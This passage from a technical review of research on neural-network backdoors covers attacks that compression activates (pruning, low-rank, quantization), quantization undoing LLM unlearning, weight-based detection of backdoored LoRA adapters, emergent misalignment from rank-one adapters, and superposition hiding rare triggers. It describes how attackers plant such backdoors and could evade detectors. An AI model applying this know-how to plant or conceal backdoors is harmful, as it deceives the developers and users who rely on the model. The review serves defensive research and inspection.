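*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) extends this reasoning to networks with many layers. Its exact formula covers changes to a single layer. It works backward from the desired output to find what that layer would have to produce, which requires the later layers to be reversible near that point. If the columns of Z are the layer's inputs and the columns of D are the required changes in its outputs, the smallest weight change is DZ⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that don't have one. With one input, the formula reduces to the linear case above.

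In a test on a small five-layer network, the formula gave a minimum change of 0.104 for the fourth layer. When that layer was trained to change the network's answer, with a penalty on large changes, a change of 0.110 succeeded and one of 0.090 failed.

A second, looser result allows every layer to change at once. If Δθ is the total change in the weights and m is the margin, the answer can change only if

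m ≤ √2 L ‖Δθ‖

where L is the most that the scores can move per unit of weight change. Evans and Tanner applied this bound to an image classifier with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one picture with a margin of 2.55, they found:

| Weights pruned | Largest fall in margin the bound allows | Actual margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
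| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The bound rules out a changed answer at 10% pruning and permits one from 11%, but the answer changed only at 17%. Evans and Tanner call this a provable threshold, but they estimated L at the original weights, and a strict proof needs a value that holds from there all the way to the pruned weights. The threshold also applies to only one picture, and other pictures may have smaller margins.

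#### Low-rank compression

Evans and Tanner also showed that low-rank approximation can activate a backdoor. This method splits a weight matrix into column-times-row pieces, keeps the strongest and discards the rest. In the last layer, each piece's contribution to the margin between two classes is the product of three numbers: its strength, the input's component along its row, and the component along its column of the difference between the two classes. Discarding a weak piece can therefore change the margin a lot for a few inputs. If its strength is 0.5 and the two components are 8 and 1, discarding it lowers the margin by 4, which turns a margin of 3 into −1. Inputs with almost no component along that row are barely affected, so accuracy on clean inputs can stay high.

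In tests of three image networks on CIFAR-10, reducing the rank of the last layer from 10 to 8 raised attack success from about 10% to between 96% and 98%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The initial 10% means the trigger had no effect before compression, since a tenth of the pictures belong to the target class anyway. On a dataset with 200 classes, reducing the rank from 200 to 190 raised attack success from below 1% to about 99%.

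The result for Phi-2, a language model that answered questions about short texts, is weaker. Attack success rose from 45.5% to 86.0% when the rank fell from 2,560 to 1,500, but the backdoor already worked almost half the time at full rank, so it was not really dormant. In another version, pruning 20% of the weights raised attack success from 32.0% to 99.3%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 90.0% to 64.5%, a loss that a developer would probably notice.

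### From one quantization method to another

An outside attacker may not know which quantization method a user will choose. Each method places its rounding boundaries differently, so a network prepared for one may be harmless under another. Dardini and colleagues tested this with two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, each with a little over a billion weights. The planted behaviour swapped friend and foe when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. Neither model did this at full precision on 1,000 artificial test messages.

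When the attack was aimed at 8-bit quantization and the user chose the same method, NLLB-200 swapped 84.0% of the labels and M2M100 swapped 86.4%. When the user instead chose NF4, a common 4-bit format, the rates were 46.3% and 5.5%. Under two other 4-bit formats, they were about 5% and 6%. The number of bits therefore doesn't determine whether the behaviour carries over to another format. Attacks aimed at NF4 itself reached 82.3% and 85.0%, so 4-bit rounding doesn't prevent the behaviour either.

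The low rates for M2M100 may partly reflect general damage to the model. Its NF4 version scored only 8.6 on an ordinary translation benchmark, against 35.4 for NLLB-200, and a model that translates badly may also fail to swap labels reliably. In another experiment in the same paper, NLLB-200 swapped only 56.0% of labels at 8 bits, so the rates may also vary between runs.

Two small chat models with a planted political slant gave a clearer result. Both favoured right-wing text after the intended 8-bit quantization, but leaned slightly the other way under NF4. Under the other 4-bit formats, the slant disappeared in one model and kept about 8% of its strength in the other. Using several quantization methods may therefore offer some protection, but the 46.3% result for NLLB-200 shows that this protection is unreliable.

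### Backdoor detectors on quantized networks

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, asked whether quantization hides an ordinary backdoor, one that works at every precision. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on German traffic signs, with a small white square as the trigger. They ran five detectors on each network at 32, 8 and 4 bits. The attack success rate stayed above 99%, except on CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, where it was 91.0%.

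Neural Cleanse was the only one of the five detectors to find a backdoor. It uses trigger inversion and flags a network if one class can be triggered by a much smaller patch than the others. It found the backdoor in both networks at 32 bits, in neither at 8 bits, and only in the traffic-sign network at 4 bits. The other four detectors missed the backdoor even at 32 bits, so quantization can't explain their failure, although Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization neutralises all five.

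Neural Cleanse seems to have failed at 8 bits because its search stopped working. At 32 bits on CIFAR-10, the attacker's class needed a patch of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, the size was exactly 27.9 for every class. Ten classes are unlikely to need patches of identical size, so the search was probably getting no useful signal from the network. Pandey and Ye blame flat regions that rounding creates in the function being searched. However, the search still worked on traffic signs at 4 bits, where rounding is coarser. The 4-bit networks were simulated by storing the rounded weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers. An inspector could convert 8-bit weights in the same way, which might well restore detection.

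The study used one type of trigger and one network design, and it reports no false-alarm rate. Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantization, whereas Tian and colleagues advise testing the compressed network. Each recommendation is right for a different kind of backdoor, so a careful inspector would test the network both before and after compression.

### Rounding can undo unlearning

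Quantization can also bring back behaviour that nobody planted. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without training a new model. A typical method trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget and uses a second objective to preserve its other knowledge.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six such methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For one of the methods, the table shows how closely a model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the originals, scored out of 100.

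| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| The same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row shows that rounding doesn't create this knowledge in a model that never had it. Across the methods that try to preserve other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Two more sophisticated 4-bit methods gave similar results on the news articles.

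Zhang and colleagues explain this by how little unlearning changes the weights. If the largest weight in a group is 200, each 4-bit rounding interval is 25 wide and each 8-bit interval about 1.6. A weight that moves by much less than the width of its interval usually rounds to the same value. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, moving each by a thousandth of an interval's width puts only about one in a thousand into a different interval. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9% of weights fell in the same 4-bit interval before and after standard unlearning. Rounding the unlearned model therefore gives nearly the same network as rounding the original.

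Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning settles on weights where forgetting is fragile, so even a small disturbance undoes it. Both explanations may be partly right, but the results favour the one in which rounding moves the model back towards the original. For one method on the news articles, 4-bit rounding also raised the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep, from 23.1 to 45.8, close to the rounded original's 48.2. A disturbance in an arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to restore that knowledge.

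#### Making the forgetting last

Changing the weights more can help unlearning survive compression, but it can also damage other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates, limited to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. With one unlearning method, this reduced the 4-bit model's score on questions about the novels from 33.7 to 4.8, but it also reduced the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

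Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on a small share of sensitive weights during unlearning, and updated only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With one method on the news articles, the 4-bit model's score for the unwanted knowledge fell from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 36.0 of a model trained without those articles. But its score for the knowledge it should keep was 38.9, compared with 46.5 for the model trained without the articles. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that restricting the update to low rank also helps forgetting survive quantization, though the benefit depends on the method and the data.

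Other unlearning methods work on the model's activations and seem less vulnerable to rounding. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found that 4-bit rounding restored a little knowledge in one model, restored none in a second, and strengthened the forgetting in a third. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts activations while the quantized model runs, so rounding has no weight edits to erase. Its overall scores at 4 and 8 bits differed by at most 0.01 in five of six settings.

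Khan and Sohel (2026) claim in *DurableUn* that no method they tested combined strong forgetting, useful general performance and robustness to 4-bit rounding. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. One of their comparison methods met all three limits in one of three runs. Their main experiments simulated rounding on a small set of added weights, and when they merged these weights into the model and quantized the whole model, they found no recovery of the forgotten information at 4 bits. Their 8-bit scores are hard to trust because they show perfect forgetting even for methods that had failed to forget at full precision.

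As of late 2026, 4-bit rounding reliably undoes the effects of the common methods that make small weight changes, while 8-bit rounding mostly preserves them. The effects of several newer methods survive 4-bit rounding on the standard tests, though some of these methods damage the model's other knowledge.

### Testing the compressed network

Testing the exact file that people will run exposes any behaviour that needs no trigger, if the tests cover the right subject. A few military messages would reveal the swapped labels, and a few passages from the novels would reveal the recovered text. The test results apply only to that file, because another quantization method may make the network behave differently.

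Smaller changes are harder to see. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found this with three ordinary chat models of three to four billion weights. After 4-bit quantization, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get round its safety training, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop does not simply mean it became safer. In another test, where the reply began with a few words of compliance, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change.

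Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random ones of the same size. The average change in compliance was close to zero in both affected models, so the effect depended on the particular pattern of errors. Halving the real errors still left Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant, although a standard measure of language ability barely moved. Another common 4-bit format did not significantly change either model's compliance rate. Testing general ability and knowing the number of bits are therefore not enough to tell whether compression has changed a model's behaviour.

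Comparing single answers can also mislead. The 8-bit versions did not differ significantly from the original models in how often they complied, but the verdict on whether a model complied changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. A tester should compare rates over many prompts and use an 8-bit version to estimate the variation from harmless rounding.

None of this reveals a backdoor that still needs a trigger after compression. The compressed network passes ordinary tests, as a conventional backdoored network does, so the inspector must search for the trigger without knowing what it looks like. The bounds on weight changes can't replace that search, because the inspector can't calculate a triggered input's margin without having that input.

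## Backdoors in low-rank adapters

A developer can also compress the change that fine-tuning makes to a model and leave the model itself at full size. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product gives the update:

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W is d by d and the update has rank r, then B is d by r and A is r by d. This reduces the number of trained values from d² to 2dr (Luong and Chen, 2026, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*). For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains 98,304 values, roughly 1% of the about 9.4 million in the full matrix.

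The trained matrices form a small file called an adapter, which users can download and combine with their own copy of the base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and that people often deploy them after only a quick check. A dishonest adapter maker can therefore plant a backdoor without touching the base model. If the spare-room prediction is right, such a small update should have little room for a backdoor alongside its official task, and any backdoor that did fit might stand out.

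### Singular values

The singular value decomposition is the standard way to split a matrix into pieces, each a column times a row. The columns all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the rows. The strength of each piece is called its singular value. A rank-16 update has at most 16 singular values above zero.

An inspector learns little from reading A and B directly, because many different pairs have the same product. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that (BM⁻¹)(MA) equals BA for any invertible r by r matrix M. The singular values of BA are therefore the same whichever of these pairs the adapter file contains.

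Two invented sets of singular values, (3, 3, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5), show what an inspector might look for. Both add up to 10. The concentration is the largest value divided by the total, which is 0.3 for the first set and 0.8 for the second. The entropy measures how evenly the total is spread:

H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ

where πⱼ is each value's share of the total. The first set has shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equal values. The second has shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which give 0.71. An update with the second set does most of its work through a single column and row.

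### Screening adapters without running them

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second set. A backdoor often links a simple trigger to a simple response, so a few strong directions might be enough to implement it. If so, an inspector could screen thousands of adapters without running them or guessing their triggers.

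Their detector reads the updates to the four attention matrices in one layer. Two of these matrices determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, and the other two determine what information it carries over. For each update, the detector calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values
- the concentration
- the entropy
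- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

This gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using models with two to three billion weights. They trained each detector on 400 benign adapters and 100 backdoored ones. The benign adapters came from eight ordinary datasets for tasks such as arithmetic, coding and question answering. The backdoored ones responded to a rare token or a short phrase, and between 1% and 5% of their training examples were poisoned. On 100 new adapters per family, half of them backdoored, every detector was 100% accurate.

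The test was small for a tool meant to screen a public site. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of benign adapters would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 50 in the test. The new adapters also had the same triggers and tasks as those used for calibration. They changed only the layer that the detector read, whereas many real adapters change every layer.

#### Which statistics carried the signal

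No single statistic would have been enough in every model family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each statistic by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored adapter above a random benign one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Averaged over the four matrices, the best statistic was kurtosis for Llama (0.979), concentration for Qwen (0.832) and entropy for Gemma (0.823). The largest singular value and the norm scored only 0.57 to 0.65. These averages count a difference in either direction, because the direction can change from model to model, so they don't establish that backdoored updates are always more concentrated than benign ones.

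In some adapters, the update also revealed the planted response. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the strongest direction of one Llama matrix into a ranked list of tokens and looked for "HACKED", the word the backdoor produced. With 5% poisoning, a piece of that word appeared at position 4.75 on average. With 1% poisoning, it was usually missing from the top 20. The detector could still flag these weaker backdoors, but an inspector could not read the response from the list. An ordinary-looking response would also be less noticeable than "HACKED".

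#### Other ranks and layers

The main experiments used rank 16 at layer 21. To compare other settings, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took four measures of how well the two groups separate, rescaled each so that the worst setting tested scored 0 and the best scored 1, and averaged them. The average is a relative score rather than an accuracy.

| Setting | Separability score |
|---|---|
| Layer 3, rank 16 | 0.27 |
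| Layer 9, rank 16 | 0.07 |
| Layer 21, rank 8 | 0.61 |
| Layer 21, rank 16 | 0.79 |
| Layer 21, rank 32 | 0.75 |
| Layer 27, rank 16 | 0.74 |

Layer mattered far more than rank. Rank 8 scored lowest at layer 21, but it should have scored highest if lower rank made backdoors stand out. The ranks tested span too narrow a range to settle that question, because even rank 32 is only about 1% of the full rank of a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix.

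### A signature that changes with the model

Lelle found a different signature in adapters for a security filter. The filter labels prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to smuggle instructions into a language model. The backdoor makes the filter label attacks as harmless when they begin with a reference to a certain internet standard. The rank-16 adapters changed seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights.

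For each of these 196 updates, Lelle calculated the norm, adjusted for the size of the matrix, and measured how much the norms varied within an adapter. This variation separated all 30 backdoored adapters from all four clean ones. If it had no connection with backdoors, such a split would happen by chance about once in 46,000 cases.

Measures of concentration did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle goes too far in concluding that the data decisively rule out a backdoor as one dominant direction, because entropy in the MLP layers was lower in the backdoored adapters, with an AUC of 0.917, and low entropy indicates concentration. Still, norms clearly worked best in Lelle's study, whereas they were the weakest statistics in the other study. The difference may be partly due to the planted responses, since producing "HACKED" requires output that the task never calls for,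 while Lelle's backdoor only has to select a label that the filter already uses.

The two studies also examined different parts of the model. In one backdoored adapter, Lelle replaced the output of a single MLP matrix, across four neighbouring layers, with the output from a clean adapter. Attack success fell from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of an attention matrix in the same way never brought attack success below 47%. A detector that examines only attention matrices could miss a backdoor of this kind.

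The norm signature did not carry over to a larger Qwen model with seven billion weights, where none of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70. Training the same clean adapter from different random starting points changed the norms about four times as much as poisoning did. In a Llama model with one billion weights, the average norm perfectly separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones, but the variation in the norm did not. A meaningless statistic would separate groups this small, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so with 19 statistics to choose from, a perfect result is weak evidence.

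Running the adapters worked better. Lelle placed various phrases before the prompts and looked for unusual changes in the labels. A threshold set on the small Qwen model correctly classified every adapter tested from the other two models. This check depends on trying phrases close enough to the trigger. When the list contained nothing related to the trigger, the check missed 13% to 17% of the backdoored adapters on the small model.

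#### A lower rank weakened the backdoor

Lelle also varied the rank while keeping the number of poisoned examples at 25.

| Rank | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

Halving the rank from 16 to 8 cut the attack's success rate by nearly half without reducing task performance, as the spare-room prediction would suggest. But every adapter trained for the same 200 steps, so a rank-8 adapter may simply learn the backdoor more slowly. Lelle did not test whether more poisoned examples would restore the success rate.

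The variation in norms separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones at both rank 8 and rank 32, so the weaker backdoor was no better hidden. But the cut-off had to change with the rank, because the one set at rank 16 would have classed every adapter at rank 8 as clean and every adapter at rank 32 as backdoored.

### Are full-rank backdoors harder to find?

Both studies examined only low-rank adapters, so neither can show that low rank made the backdoors easier to find. That requires a comparison with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight independently.

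In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested one detector on both kinds of model. Like Khilar, they subtract the base model's weights. They then take the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two matrices per layer. At run time, they measure how closely the model's activations line up with each direction, and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen in ordinary conversations.

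The table shows the share of triggered inputs that the detector caught by the end of the model's answer, for three kinds of trigger. The false alarm rate was below 1% for the models in the first two columns and around 1% for those in the third.

| Trigger | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single trigger | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Two triggers needed together | 100% | 100% | 56% |
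| Several triggers | 67% | 93% | 73% |

In the first two columns, full-rank backdoors appear at least as easy to catch as low-rank ones, but the comparison can't rank the two methods because the two sets of models learned from different data. Zhong and Raghunathan downloaded the LoRA models and trained the full-rank models themselves. They had earlier trained full-rank models on the dataset that came with the LoRA models. Those were much harder to monitor than the LoRA models for one kind of trigger and slightly easier for another, but they gave incoherent answers, so Zhong and Raghunathan replaced them. The comparison does show that a detector can work well without any limit on rank.

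A short argument in the same paper helps explain this. Suppose training repeatedly feeds a layer the same input v. Each step changes the weights by a column times the row vᵀ, so after T steps the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

where η is the step size and each g is a column that says how the layer's output should change. However many steps there are, the total is still one column times one row, so its rank is one. Real training inputs vary, so this holds only roughly. Still, full fine-tuning on a fixed trigger may produce a concentrated change even though nothing forces it to.

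An attacker who knows about the detector could try to avoid the pattern it looks for. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that training could spread a malicious update more evenly over several matrices or directions, perhaps weakening the backdoor, but they did not test this. A rank-16 update has only 16 directions per matrix to spread over, which might help the inspector, although 16 equal singular values would be enough to lower the concentration to 0.06. Zhong and Raghunathan say that their method is not robust to such attackers either. For example, reordering the model's internal units would make the subtraction meaningless, although the unusually large difference in weights would reveal the reordering.

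### Low-rank training as a repair

Rank also matters when someone tries to remove a backdoor. In the pruning experiments, fine-tuning the original weights on clean data weakened many of the backdoors. Luong and Chen instead studied fine-tuning a backdoored base model with LoRA. The table shows attack success after clean fine-tuning on film reviews, with a rare word as the trigger. The last column is for a modified form of LoRA that they propose.

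| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Modified LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| RoBERTa | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |

Ordinary LoRA left the backdoor almost untouched. Full fine-tuning was better at removing it, but also failed on a test of grammatical judgement, where attack success stayed above 98%.

Luong and Chen attribute a backdoor's survival after LoRA fine-tuning to the update's small size and direction, whereas earlier work blamed its low rank. Suppose the frozen weights put the attacker's class ahead of the correct class by 6 on a triggered input, and the LoRA update raises the correct class by 0.2 relative to the attacker's. The correct class wins only if the update is multiplied by more than 6/0.2 = 30. Luong and Chen prove a general version for a linear classifier, in which the necessary factor grows with the ratio of the frozen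 weights' largest singular value to the update's. In the models they measured, the update's largest singular value was far smaller than that of the frozen weights. Enlarging the update helps only if it favours the correct class when the trigger is present.

Their experiments support this account. When they multiplied a finished LoRA update by increasing factors, attack success stayed near its maximum up to a certain factor, then dropped sharply. A very large factor also reduced clean accuracy. Multiplying an update by a constant doesn't change its rank, so low rank alone can't have kept attack success high. The modified LoRA is still low-rank, but it temporarily drops some of the frozen weights during training, steers the update away from their main directions, and enlarges it afterwards. It was less reliable when the trigger was a whole sentence, and on the grammar test it left attack success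 at 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues propose that a backdoor dominates an adapter's update, and they cite work by Luong and Chen in support. But Luong and Chen studied backdoors in frozen base models, and their adapters contained only the attempted repair.

### What one column and one row can carry

A rank-one adapter for a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has just 6,144 trained numbers. It computes a single number from the layer's input and adds one fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the output. It can still change a model's behaviour far beyond the examples used to train it.

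The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Training on insecure code can lead a model to express hatred of women or a wish to destroy humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) credits Turner and others (2025) and Soligo and others (2025) with showing that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause this. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model by training one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to eight harmless questions much more often.

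Other parts of the original account held up less well. Turner and others had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden rotation of the adapter's direction during training. Rao and colleagues saw such a rotation when they first trained the model on harmful advice, but not when they retrained it on safe advice and then on harmful advice again. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* cites work by Isayama and others (2026) that found the same rotation during training on harmless data, so an inspector can't treat the rotation as a sign of misalignment.

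The statistics used to screen adapters also become much less useful at rank one, because this most extreme compression removes the pattern that the detector was designed to find. With only one singular value, the concentration is always 1 and the entropy is always 0, whether or not the adapter is harmful. The largest singular value equals the norm, so only the norm and the kurtosis can still distinguish one update from another.

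Rank-one adapters can also carry useful abilities. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained one for every attention and MLP matrix in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Together, the adapters had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model, yet they achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests. On one set of mathematics problems, they raised the score from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% after full fine-tuning. These results make it unlikely that Lelle's rank-8 adapters were too small to hold a simple backdoor.

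The adapters were small but still hard to interpret. Ward and colleagues recorded the single value that each of the 448 adapters passed on and asked a language model to describe what activated it. Only 22% had one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* argues that this is unavoidable, since one direction has to carry everything that the fine-tuning taught. The low share is also what the crowding prediction implies. A second network, trained to split the 448 values into about 2,000 features, raised the share with one clear meaning to 62%, so the information was present, but an inspector had to expand the compressed form to read it.

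#### Low rank can spread a behaviour more widely

Low rank may also affect what a model learns from the same examples. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on insecure code. After rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on identical data.

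Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update may lower the training error more easily by strengthening a harmful tendency the model already has than by learning the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow habit directly. The evidence is limited to one model family, and the two methods used different learning rates. The contrast also depends on the data, because full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made about 19% of answers misaligned.

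If their explanation is right, low rank made this problem easier to notice. A tester who asked the LoRA model enough general questions would see something wrong, while the fully fine-tuned model would pass the same test but could still write insecure code.

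## Packing more features into fewer dimensions

Ward and colleagues' rank-one adapters may have been hard to interpret because each had to represent several features with a single number. A narrow layer could have the same problem if it holds more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The crowding prediction relies on superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn it under certain conditions. The researchers generated the input features, so they could check exactly which ones a network kept. This check isn't possible with a language model, because nobody has a complete list of its features.

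### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the input:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the weight matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back by measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction. Training minimises the loss

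L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over all features and inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which sets how heavily errors on it count.

Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing by storing more than m features. The loss then behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second is interference, which grows when two directions overlap. Wⱼ · Wᵢ measures the overlap, and for directions of length one it is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The best a linear network can do is keep the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drop the others.

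The ReLU makes some interference harmless because it turns negative totals into zero. Suppose a network has to store two features in one dimension. It can give the first the direction +1 and the second −1, so that h is positive when only the first is active and negative when only the second is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active with probability p. Sharing the dimension fails only when both features are active, which gives an error of 2p². Dropping one feature gives an error of p, which is 50 times larger when p is 0.01.

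Elhage and colleagues saw the same change when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. In further tests with one extra feature, they found what they call a phase change, in which the best arrangement jumps between dropping that feature, overlapping it with another and giving it its own dimension.

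### Five features in two dimensions

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. For directions of length one, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five totals are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative totals but leaves false readings of 0.31 for the two neighbouring features.

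A negative bias can also remove the false readings on neighbouring features, but it makes weaker features read too low. With a bias of −0.45 and feature directions about a fifth longer, a feature of strength 1 reads as exactly 1 and its neighbours read as zero, but a feature of strength 0.5 reads as only 0.28. The trained pentagons used a milder form of this correction.

Two active features cause more trouble. The table gives the readings without a bias.

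| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, feature 2 is absent but its reading is three times as high as those of the two features that are present. Such mistakes matter little if they are rare. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, the probability that at least one of the other four is active alongside a given active feature is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If each is active on 20% of inputs, the probability is 59%.

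### A trigger as a rare feature

A backdoor's trigger is rare by design, because a common one would soon expose the backdoor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Narrowing a backdoored network might therefore leave the trigger in place but move its direction closer to those of other features. This is an inference from the toy model, which contains no backdoor.

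If the inference is right, the trigger would also be harder to remove. Suppose feature 1 of the pentagon is a trigger, and an inspector deletes its direction from h. That leaves one dimension, along which features 2 and 3 point the same way, with lengths of 0.95 and 0.59, and features 4 and 5 point the other way. The network can no longer distinguish 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The inspector could instead block the output that reads feature 1 and leave the other four readings intact. In a deep network, however, many later neurons may use the same mixed values.

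Superposition can also mislead an inspector who measures how well a feature can be predicted from the activations. In the example of two features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear prediction explains only half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the prediction explains about 99% when p is 0.01. A low linear score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent or that the network can't use it.

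But storing a rare feature also does little to reduce the network's average training loss. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged as a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and made one of them rarer. The other directions moved closer to it, and below a certain frequency the network dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. For the network to store a rare trigger, the trigger must therefore have a large effect on the loss when it appears. An attacker can arrange this by making the trigger determine the correct answer on every poisoned example, and can also include it in training far more often than it will appear in use.

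The closest test of network width supports the spare-room prediction. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) studied backdoors in federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model. One task used models with embedding and hidden layers of width 25, 50, 100 or 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 and above, and got harder as the model got narrower. The narrower models were also worse at their main task. The experiment measured whether the backdoor worked, but not how much its trigger overlapped with other features in the models that learned it.

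Lasnier and colleagues found that the Latin trigger overlaps with ordinary language processing, but the model may be reusing parts that already do what the backdoor needs, so the overlap doesn't show a shortage of space. Researchers could test for a shortage directly by planting the same backdoor in networks of several widths, comparing how much the trigger's direction overlaps with other directions, and measuring how much ordinary ability is lost when the trigger is removed.

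### How much interference a network can bear

Superposition has limits. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of n directions of length one in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders:

Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

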